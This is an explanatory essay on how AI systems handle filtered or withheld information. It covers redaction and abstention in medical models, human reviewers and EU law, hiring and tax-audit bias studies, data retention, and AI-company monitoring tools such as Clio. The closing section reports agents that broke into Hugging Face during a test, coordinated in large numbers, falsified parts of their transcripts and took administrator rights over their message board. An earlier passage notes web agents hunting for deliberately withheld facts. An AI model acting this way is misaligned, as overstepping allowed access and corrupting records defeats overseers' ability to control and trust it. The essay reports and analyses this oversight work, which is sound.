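A model that refuses often is not necessarily more reliable when it does answer. In the third row, the model needlessly refuses another 140 cases that it could have answered with 95% accuracy. The error rate among its remaining answers goes up slightly because the affected cases now make up a larger share of them.

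Requesting the fact works best in this example because the model can answer every case and the hospital has to release a withheld fact in only 240 of them.

### Marking gaps and checking for them

The first remedy is for the filter to mark each removal with the kind of information it removed. "[COUNTRY, visited within the past month]" gives a model much more information than "[REDACTED]" does. The filter should also distinguish withheld fields from empty ones, so that the model doesn't treat withheld travel history as no travel.

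The instructions should then allow the model not to answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that an explicit option to abstain on medical questions helped far more than a larger model or more elaborate prompting. But when Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain" as a choice, models still often picked a wrong answer.

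A second remedy is to check separately, before the model answers, whether the text is sufficient. Because models get many answers right even when the text fails this check, Joren and colleagues did not have the model abstain at every failure. They combined the check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and let the operator choose how cautious the system should be. Among the questions the model still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% in many settings, though in one setting the check added nothing. Confidence alone can be a poor guide in medicine. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a patient unlike any in its training the same confidence score as a textbook case.

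The wording of the check matters for filtered text. Joren and colleagues define sufficiency in a way that allows text to be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. The bank complaint with invented dates would pass a sufficiency check, because it shows a report made after 19 days. The silently filtered referral letter might pass too, since influenza is a plausible diagnosis. It would be better to ask the model to name any missing fact that could change the answer, which is close to asking for the value of information.

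Google now sells a system that checks whether its searches have missed any needed information and identifies what is missing. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies. A checking agent records this and has the system search for "rashes" or "adverse events", which finds the missing information. The system answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. Rashtchian and Juan compare it with a much simpler system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over that system came from the check.

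Continuing to search for a missing fact is useful when the first search overlooked the file containing it, but risky when someone withheld the fact on purpose. The agent might look for it elsewhere, as the web agents described in *GapLeak* did. The check should therefore allow further searching only for facts that nobody withheld.

### Requesting one withheld field

For withheld facts, the model needs an approved way to ask. A hospital could set it up like this:

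1. The model gives a provisional answer, names one withheld field and explains how that field could change the answer.
2. Software checks whether hospital policy allows the field to be released for this task. If it does, the software releases only as much detail as the task needs, such as the country and the number of days since the patient returned.
3. The software starts a new conversation with the original text and the released detail.
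4. It logs the request, the reason, what it released and both answers.
5. If policy forbids the release, the case goes to a person who may see the full letter.

The main drawback is that a model may ask for more than it needs. A model that asked as readily as Qwen did would often obtain extra data when the letter was already sufficient, and a model with no limit on requests could rebuild the whole record one field at a time. The hospital can cap the number of requests per case and use the log to revise its filter. If travel history often changes the classification of patients with a fever, the filter should leave it in their letters. If occupation never changes a classification, the hospital can stop releasing it, after checking that the log contains enough rare cases to justify this.

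Labels can also reveal what they are supposed to hide. A reader who sees "Psychiatric history withheld" learns that the patient has one. The hospital could avoid this by putting the same list of possibly withheld fields on every letter, whether or not the patient has anything recorded under them. The list would reveal nothing about the individual, but the model would request more fields that turn out to be empty. That is probably worth it for psychiatric history or HIV status, but a specific label is usually better for something less sensitive, such as a recent trip.

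## Giving human reviewers enough to disagree

A hospital that won't release a fact to a model can send the case to a person. Human review is also the usual safeguard when the model does answer. Either way, the reviewer can correct the model only if they can see evidence against its answer.

Suppose a model labels referral letters "urgent" or "not urgent", each label is right 90% of the time, and a nurse sees only the label. About nine in ten of any reversals she makes will be wrong, so her best policy is to confirm every label. Seeing more of the case lets her catch more kinds of error.

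| What the nurse sees | Errors she could catch |
|---|---|
| The label | None, except by luck |
| The label and the model's summary | A label that doesn't fit the summary |
| The label and the filtered letter | Also facts that the summary left out or got wrong |
| The label and the full letter | Also errors that the filter caused |

### The legal standard

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

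Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if an employee just approves whatever the system recommends. The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. A nurse who has only the filtered letter can't consider all the relevant data if the filter removed some of it.

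The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used these scores when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this depended on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case: a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, they would have to ask a bank that doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

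The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and courts might not extend it to a nurse and a model in the same hospital. But it suggests that a model's actual influence matters more than whether a person signs off. If reviewers confirm nearly every output and have no means of disagreeing, an organization will struggle to show that people made the decisions.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act currently requires companies to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and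 border control.

Article 14 doesn't state that overseers must see the data behind an output. An "override" button would meet one of its requirements, but it wouldn't help a nurse detect an error that the filter caused. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, although Article 22 of the GDPR does. A July 2026 amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

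### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers miss many errors even when nobody has hidden anything from them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and roughly the same share of omissions. Language models that check clinical notes are particularly bad at detecting omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made them usable for this. A hospital therefore can't assume that an automated overseer will catch what a human reviewer misses.

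Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied what reviewers need to see of an agent's work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows a log of its steps beside screenshots. For one task in the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

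Another participant was ordering food. The agent's log recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants then judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

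| Format | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. Each format had its own set of tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

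In the third study, a new interface based on the specification helped twelve participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. They were also more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. A designer therefore shouldn't judge a review screen by how confident its users feel.

A larger experiment had better results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt collection cases from Los Angeles, in which the court could rule without hearing from the defendant. Some students, chosen at random, had only the court filings. The others also had an AI assistant that stated whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on. These students could open the page each quotation came from.

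Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. Each group completed 204 reviews, including 18 in which the creditor had requested more than its complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these excessive requests, compared with 11 for students without it. The assisted students also corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a mistake that unassisted students had avoided.

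Both groups could read the full filings, so the experiment can't show how much the quotations helped. But it is good evidence that people can correct a model when they have the source material and time to read it. The students had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own staff have about four. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in six that should have ruled out a judgment entirely.

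*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of these studies removed facts from the reviewer's copy and measured how many more errors got through. The best evidence on the effect of withholding facts comes from hiring, where researchers have observed real employers deciding with and without a particular fact.

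### Résumés without names

A French law of 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never enforced it. Instead, the public employment service began a voluntary trial in 2009, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015). For each job, an employment agent selected suitable applicants. The researchers then randomly assigned the firm to receive either ordinary résumés or versions without the name, address, age, gender, nationality, photograph and family details.

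*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, reports that anonymous résumés hurt the minority candidates they were meant to help. These were immigrants, children of immigrants and people living in deprived neighbourhoods. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates' with ordinary résumés, and about 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

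Behaghel and colleagues attribute this partly to which firms took part. About 62% of the invited firms agreed to join, and these were more likely than the others to interview minority candidates when the candidates' identities were visible. Firms that wanted to favour such candidates could no longer identify them.

Anonymity also changed how firms read the rest of the résumé. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their work history. Firms tended to overlook these gaps when they knew the candidate's background, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for these candidates to find work. Anonymous résumés still showed the gaps, but J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that firms lacked the information to put them in context.

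The trial doesn't show that anonymous résumés harm minority candidates everywhere. Firms that discriminate against these candidates were probably less interested in joining, and anonymity might have improved those firms' decisions. The French government still abandoned the policy in 2015, drawing partly on these results.

### Applications without criminal records

Employers can also replace a missing fact with a guess. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications. Supporters hoped they would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were young men with distinctively Black or white names, and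 some had a felony conviction.

Convictions mattered a great deal to employers who asked about them. Applicants without a record received 63% more callbacks than those with one. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the callback rates by race at the companies that removed the question:

| | Black applicants | White applicants' advantage |
|---|---|---|
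| Before the law | 10.7% | 0.8 points (7% more callbacks) |
| After the law | 10.4% | 4.4 points (43% more callbacks) |

The small gap before the law was not statistically significant. Afterwards, white applicants with a record received many more callbacks, while Black applicants without one received substantially fewer. Those Black applicants could no longer show that they had no conviction.

Agan and Starr think that employers used race to guess who had a criminal record and greatly overestimated the real difference between the groups. The applications also showed whether someone had a high school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. This predicts a criminal record much more strongly than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks. So employers did not make the best use of the information they still had.

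Callbacks are only one step towards a job, and the evidence on employment is less settled. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in the data behind a different study that had found these laws reduced employment among minority men. That result held in one national survey but not in another.

An employer looking at one application would not have noticed any of this, because the gap appears only when someone compares many decisions by race. Removing a fact from a review screen likewise doesn't stop a reviewer from taking it into account. A reviewer who thinks the fact matters may estimate it badly from whatever is left.

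### When withholding context helps

Anonymous hiring in Helsinki had the result that France had hoped for. In 2020, the city hid applicants' names, addresses, ages, language skills and schools when it hired for 13 job titles. Managers used the remaining information to choose whom to interview, then received the full files. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) estimates that this eliminated the hiring gap between applicants with foreign and Finnish names. The study found no effect on how long the people hired stayed or how much they earned, so there was no sign that managers had made worse choices.

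The pilot was small, with 2,773 applicants and 62 hires, and left out jobs that the city struggled to fill. Kanninen and colleagues suggest that it went better than the French trial because managers couldn't choose whether to take part. It may also have helped that Helsinki showed managers how long applicants had worked but not the dates, which would have hidden many career gaps. The city would then have removed both the misleading gaps and the context needed to interpret them, while the French trial removed only the context.

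Forensic scientists have a related problem, which is that background information can sway their judgment. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match years earlier. The examiners didn't recognize the prints. The researchers led them to believe that the pair came from a famous case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was tiny, and the false story was unusually suggestive.

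Some background is relevant to a case but not to the examiner's part of it. A suspect's confession is evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether two prints have the same ridges. If it sways the examiner, the court will in effect count the confession twice, once directly and once as part of the fingerprint evidence.

Sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA analysis in 2008, deals with this by controlling the order in which examiners receive information. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records which genetic profiles could have contributed to it before seeing the suspect's profile. This order matters because an ambiguous sample can easily seem to fit a profile that the analyst already has in mind. The record also shows whether the interpretation changed after the analyst saw the suspect's profile.

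A model's answer can sway the person reviewing it, as a suggestive background story can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes a study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. The paper's remedies include having reviewers judge the case themselves before they see the recommendation.

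Sequential unmasking differs from data minimization, though the two can work together. A privacy filter removes details that could identify someone, while a forensic laboratory delays showing examiners details that don't bear on the judgment at hand. In the referral case, the nurse should see the trip to Mozambique from the start because it is medical evidence. She doesn't need the patient's name, and she should see the model's label only after forming her own view.

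### A procedure for staged review

A hospital could combine these findings as follows:

1. Clinicians list the facts that could reverse the decision. For a letter about a fever, these might be recent travel, time since return, pregnancy and immune disorders. The list should include facts that change the meaning of others, as the French candidates' backgrounds did.
2. The nurse sees those facts in the letter's own words, before the model's answer, and records a provisional judgment.
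3. The software then shows the model's label and summary beside the relevant passages of the letter. It also lists the model's assumptions and any fields that the filter withheld.
4. If the nurse needs another field, she requests it and gives a reason. The software opens that field and logs the request.
5. She confirms the label, changes it or records that she could not decide and what was missing. If her view changed after she saw the model's answer, she notes why.

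Suppose the model labels the engineer's letter "probable influenza, not urgent" because it received only the filtered copy. The nurse has already read "flew home from northern Mozambique nine days ago" and marked the case urgent. The model's reasons sound sensible, but she can point to a specific fact against them.

The option to record "could not decide" matters because a form with only "confirm" and "override" pushes uncertain reviewers towards confirming. With such a form, a nurse who agrees with 950 labels, disagrees with 10 and is unsure about 40 could end up confirming 990, which would be reported as 99% agreement. In the study of summary formats, participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues realized during the study that this was a valid answer for several tasks. In the experiment with law students, by contrast, the software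 marked any requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time, and a hospital that did the same would be recording a lack of time as approval.

Asking reviewers for a judgment before showing them the model's answer also takes time. If it adds two minutes per letter, 1,000 letters will take about 33 extra hours. A hospital that can't spare those hours could use this step only for a random sample and for letters with a warning sign, such as a fever after travel. It should still show reviewers the decisive facts for every letter, since reading one line about travel takes seconds.

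### How much private material reviewers should see

Each additional reader could misuse or leak a record. In a small town, a nurse may know the patient. Extra details can also bias a reviewer, as names apparently did in Helsinki before the pilot. Staged access reduces both risks because the reviewer opens the most sensitive material only when there is a reason to.

Letting reviewers open full letters reduces patients' privacy, and a hospital can estimate by how much. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 letters a month. Nurses see the decisive facts from every letter and request the full text of 80. They also open 50 at random, because they won't know to request a letter if they don't suspect that a fact is missing. At most 130 patients then have their whole letter read, instead of 1,000.

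Suppose that ten letters a month contain a decisive fact that the clinicians forgot to list, and that nothing else in those letters would make a nurse suspicious. A 5% random sample will include one such letter about every two months. That may be enough to reveal that the list needs changing, but too late for most of the patients affected.

Whether this is acceptable depends on who the reviewer is and how much harm a missed fact could cause. A triage nurse works for the hospital treating the patient, has a duty of confidentiality, and may already have access to the record. The privacy gained by hiding the letter from her is small compared with the risk of missing malaria, so she should normally be able to open the whole letter without asking. A contractor who checks the model's grammar or formatting has no role in the patient's care and rarely needs more than a redacted copy.

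Many reviewers fall between these two, such as a bank employee who checks refused loans or a city official who screens job applications. For them, logged requests are a reasonable compromise as long as the bank or city answers quickly and doesn't penalize people for asking. If opening a field takes a day and reviewers each have 50 cases to finish by evening, few will ask, and the log will make it look as if the redacted file was enough when it wasn't.

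## Keeping the data that auditors and investigators need

A nurse who can read the full letter can correct the model's answer about that patient, but she can't tell from it whether the model sends one ethnic group home more often than another. Auditors check that by comparing many patients whose ethnicity is on record. Investigators may have to explain a failure discovered months later, which they can't do if the hospital has deleted the letters. Both often need data that wasn't used in the original decision.

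### Tax audits without race data

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so race plays no direct part in its choice of returns to audit. For years this also made it hard to check whether the IRS audited one racial group more heavily than others. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, that changed after a 2021 executive order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists and Stanford researchers then analysed more than 148 million anonymized returns and about 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014.

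In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated race from taxpayers' names and where they lived. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, gives the difference as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together, these figures imply audit rates of roughly 1.2% to 1.6% for Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% for everyone else.

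The result is a range because a name and an address give only a probability that someone is Black. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works.

| | Chance that each person is Black | People | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 1,000 | 12 |
| Group B | 20% | 1,000 | 6 |

One method counts each audit in group A as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else, and does the reverse in group B. Black taxpayers then have an audit rate of (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6) / 1,000, or 1.08%, and others have a rate of 0.72%, a ratio of 1.5. This method assumes that Black and other taxpayers in the same group face the same audit rate, so it understates the gap if Black taxpayers face a higher rate than others in their group.

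Another method assumes that the audit rate depends only on race and not on the group. If b is the rate for Black taxpayers and n the rate for others, then

0.8b + 0.2n = 1.2%

0.2b + 0.8n = 0.6%

which gives b = 1.4% and n = 0.4%, a ratio of 3.5. This overstates the gap if people in group A face more audits whatever their race. If race and group both raise the audit rate, the true ratio lies somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5.

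Elzayn and colleagues call their approach partial identification, which means estimating a range instead of a single number, under stated assumptions. The range would be wrong if those assumptions failed, for example if Black taxpayers faced fewer audits than neighbours with similar names. But even the low end of the range is a nearly threefold gap, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how large the gap is.

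Much of the gap came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Black taxpayers make 21% of these claims but face 43% of these audits. A Black claimant was therefore nearly three times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so differences in who claims the credit can't fully explain the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues also simulated other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Picking the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their rates tended to rise when the selection was designed to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax, or to avoid audits that find nothing. These look like technical choices, and nobody could have seen their effect without an estimate of race.

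Other US agencies have the same problem. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Jennifer King and colleagues, 2023) describes federal law as a nearly 50-year experiment in data minimization. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share records with each other, and the Paperwork Reduction Act limits what they collect. King and colleagues found that agencies broadly agreed they should check for racial disparities, but major ones did not collect the data and might not be allowed to link their records to another agency's. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture filled the gap by having staff judge people's race by looking at them, so minimization there made the government's race data worse without stopping its collection.

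### What European law allows

The GDPR treats data about race, health, religion and sexual orientation as special-category data, which an organization may use only under a specific exception. Sex and age are ordinary personal data. The original AI Act let companies that build high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, amended this permission. The European Commission had proposed extending it to anyone who builds or uses an AI system or model. PwC's *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* lists conditions in the proposal, including that synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice and that the organization limits reuse of the data. The National Law Review reports that in January the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such use only where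 strictly necessary and with a clearly limited scope. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May that included a permission for bias detection, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Before collecting any sensitive data, an organization that wants to rely on the permission should therefore record why other data was not good enough. Even with the permission, a bank that has never asked its customers about their ethnicity still has to estimate it or ask them, and they may refuse.

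### Measuring bias with less data

The main objection to collecting data on race is that an organization suspected of discrimination could use the data to discriminate. US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race so that regulators can compare decisions, but most other lenders generally may not ask. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) argues that the ability to detect bias in algorithms may depend on how disputes over collecting such data are resolved. People may also dislike being classified by race, and estimates of race based on surnames will be wrong for many of them.

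Some methods avoid classifying individuals. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduces BIRDiE, which aims to estimate the gap between groups accurately rather than make the best possible guess about each person. This gives researchers less reason to collect and link more personal data. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a similar principle at LinkedIn, which wants to compare groups without assigning any member a single race. Members can opt out, which could bias the results if those who opt out differ from the rest.

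Sampling can greatly reduce how many people have to disclose their race. Suppose Black taxpayers make up 12% of the population and the true audit rates are 1.4% for them and 0.4% for others. If the agency asks 1,000 audited and 1,000 unaudited taxpayers for their race, it should find about 323 Black people in the audited sample and 119 in the other. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency has asked only 2,000 people. The main weakness is that people who have just been audited may refuse to tell the agency anything more.

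An agency can keep race data away from the people who make decisions by having a separate organization hold it. For example, a statistics office could store race under case codes, receive the agency's outcomes under the same codes, and return only the audit rate for each group. If the office and the agency don't trust each other, they can use secure multi-party computation to calculate the same rates without either seeing the other's records. This takes far less computation than running a language model under secure multi-party computation.

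Totals can still expose people. If a group has one member in a town and the published audit rate for that group is 100%, the rate reveals that this person was audited. The usual remedies are leaving out small groups or adding random noise to the figures, but *Equity and Privacy* (2021) points out that both can erase small minorities from the data. A sample of 1,000 would also contain only about one member of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. For such groups, an auditor may need to invite people to take part directly and combine several years of data.

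### Zero retention and the duty to keep logs

Auditors need facts about people to check for bias, and investigators need an AI system's records to find out what it did. Many customers pay for services that don't keep those records. Under a zero-retention agreement, an AI company stores neither the customer's prompts nor the model's answers after returning them.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. These duties take effect at the same time as the other postponed rules for high-risk systems.

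Zero retention can be compatible with logging, because the Act doesn't require a log to contain every prompt in full or the model's supplier to hold it. A hospital can buy access to a model under zero retention and keep its own log. However, that log won't help against misuse spread across many customers' accounts, because no single customer sees the whole pattern.

AI companies changed their terms in 2026 for this reason. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records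 each access.

Many customers objected to the 30-day retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, law firms and health care providers had been unable to adopt them. In September, Anthropic announced a system that will store monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until that system is ready. The headline overstates the change, because the 30-day rule remains the default for these models.

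The table shows the terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and in OpenAI's developer documentation. These terms apply to businesses that connect their own software to the models.

| Arrangement | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, most models | No prompts or answers by default, though some features store data |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers for 30 days, unless it authorizes zero retention |
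| Anthropic, flagged conversations | Prompts and answers for up to two years, even under zero retention |
| OpenAI, default | Monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No prompts or answers from eligible features, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. Because zero retention has exceptions, a hospital should read them before promising patients that their data won't be retained.

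OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a way for the company to look for patterns without storing text it can read. The conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys only the customer has. Software examines related requests together and reports the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff do not see the text, even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it.

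This protects honest customers well, because a customer flagged by mistake can look up what happened and show OpenAI the relevant messages. But a customer that is itself misusing the model has no reason to share anything, so OpenAI's staff have to act on an alert they can't check. Anthropic's 30-day rule gives investigators better evidence, but it also creates another copy of every customer's data.

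### Monitoring patterns of use

An AI company that does hold conversations still has far too many for people to read, and most are none of its employees' business. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models without reading individual chats:

1. A model describes each conversation briefly, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
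2. A program groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, their audit found no private information in the final summaries. Clio also found a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search engines. None of those conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so someone reading them one at a time would probably have missed the network.

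The 94% figure is for common topics, and grouping hides rare ones. If the minimum group size is 50 conversations and 12 people ask for help with the same dangerous task, the summaries won't mention those requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that any kind of behaviour is absent. Clio also leaves out certain customers, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

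Safety investigators need to be able to identify people, so for their work Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and lets a few authorized employees trace results to individual accounts. The version that protects privacy best is good for publishing statistics.

Even privacy-protected summaries may leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn that person's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

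In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three research institutions run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic staff reviewed every summary before sharing it, and testers hired to attack the system could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who insert conversations into the data, though this would take a great many accounts or messages in practice. The weakness seems more serious for published summaries than for those that only a few employees see.

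*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a second Anthropic tool, which focuses on individual users. It monitors a feature that lets the model operate a computer, where one click may be harmless but thousands may be advertising fraud. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines the summaries, usually those of one user, into a report that rates the possible harm and cites examples. If a reviewer thinks the report shows a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

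Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. These are good results, but a summary with minor omissions could pass, and an omitted detail may be what makes an action harmful. If 2% of summaries are incomplete, a user with 200 interactions will have about four incomplete ones. The reports on whole users are harder to check, and Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for them.

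The tool flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its list of harms did not mention them. But its summaries, like compaction, can lose a detail that turns out to matter, so they can't replace the stored text. The random sample also covers only users whose report already looked suspicious. Reading a few harmless-looking reports alongside the original text would show how often the tool misses something.

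### What METR could examine

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what they saw.

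They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Without these records, they could hardly have established that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack, or why the agents did so.

OpenAI's choice of records affected the investigators' early work. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that had other roles. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some duplicates of the first set. To check this collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well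 over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small sections.

Several limits remained:

| Limit | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July | METR did not examine similar behaviour in training since May, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents | METR could not run new tests on it |
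| OpenAI withheld some details of how that model was trained and used | Readers can't judge whether they help explain the behaviour |
| The transcripts had no times for individual actions | METR had to reconstruct an approximate sequence |

The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week but provides little evidence of how likely the behaviour is to happen again.

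OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI made no removals important to the conclusions except those noted in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about wording.

The records were not fully reliable. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified as experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages, but it couldn't rule it out. An earlier copy, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have shown whether they did.

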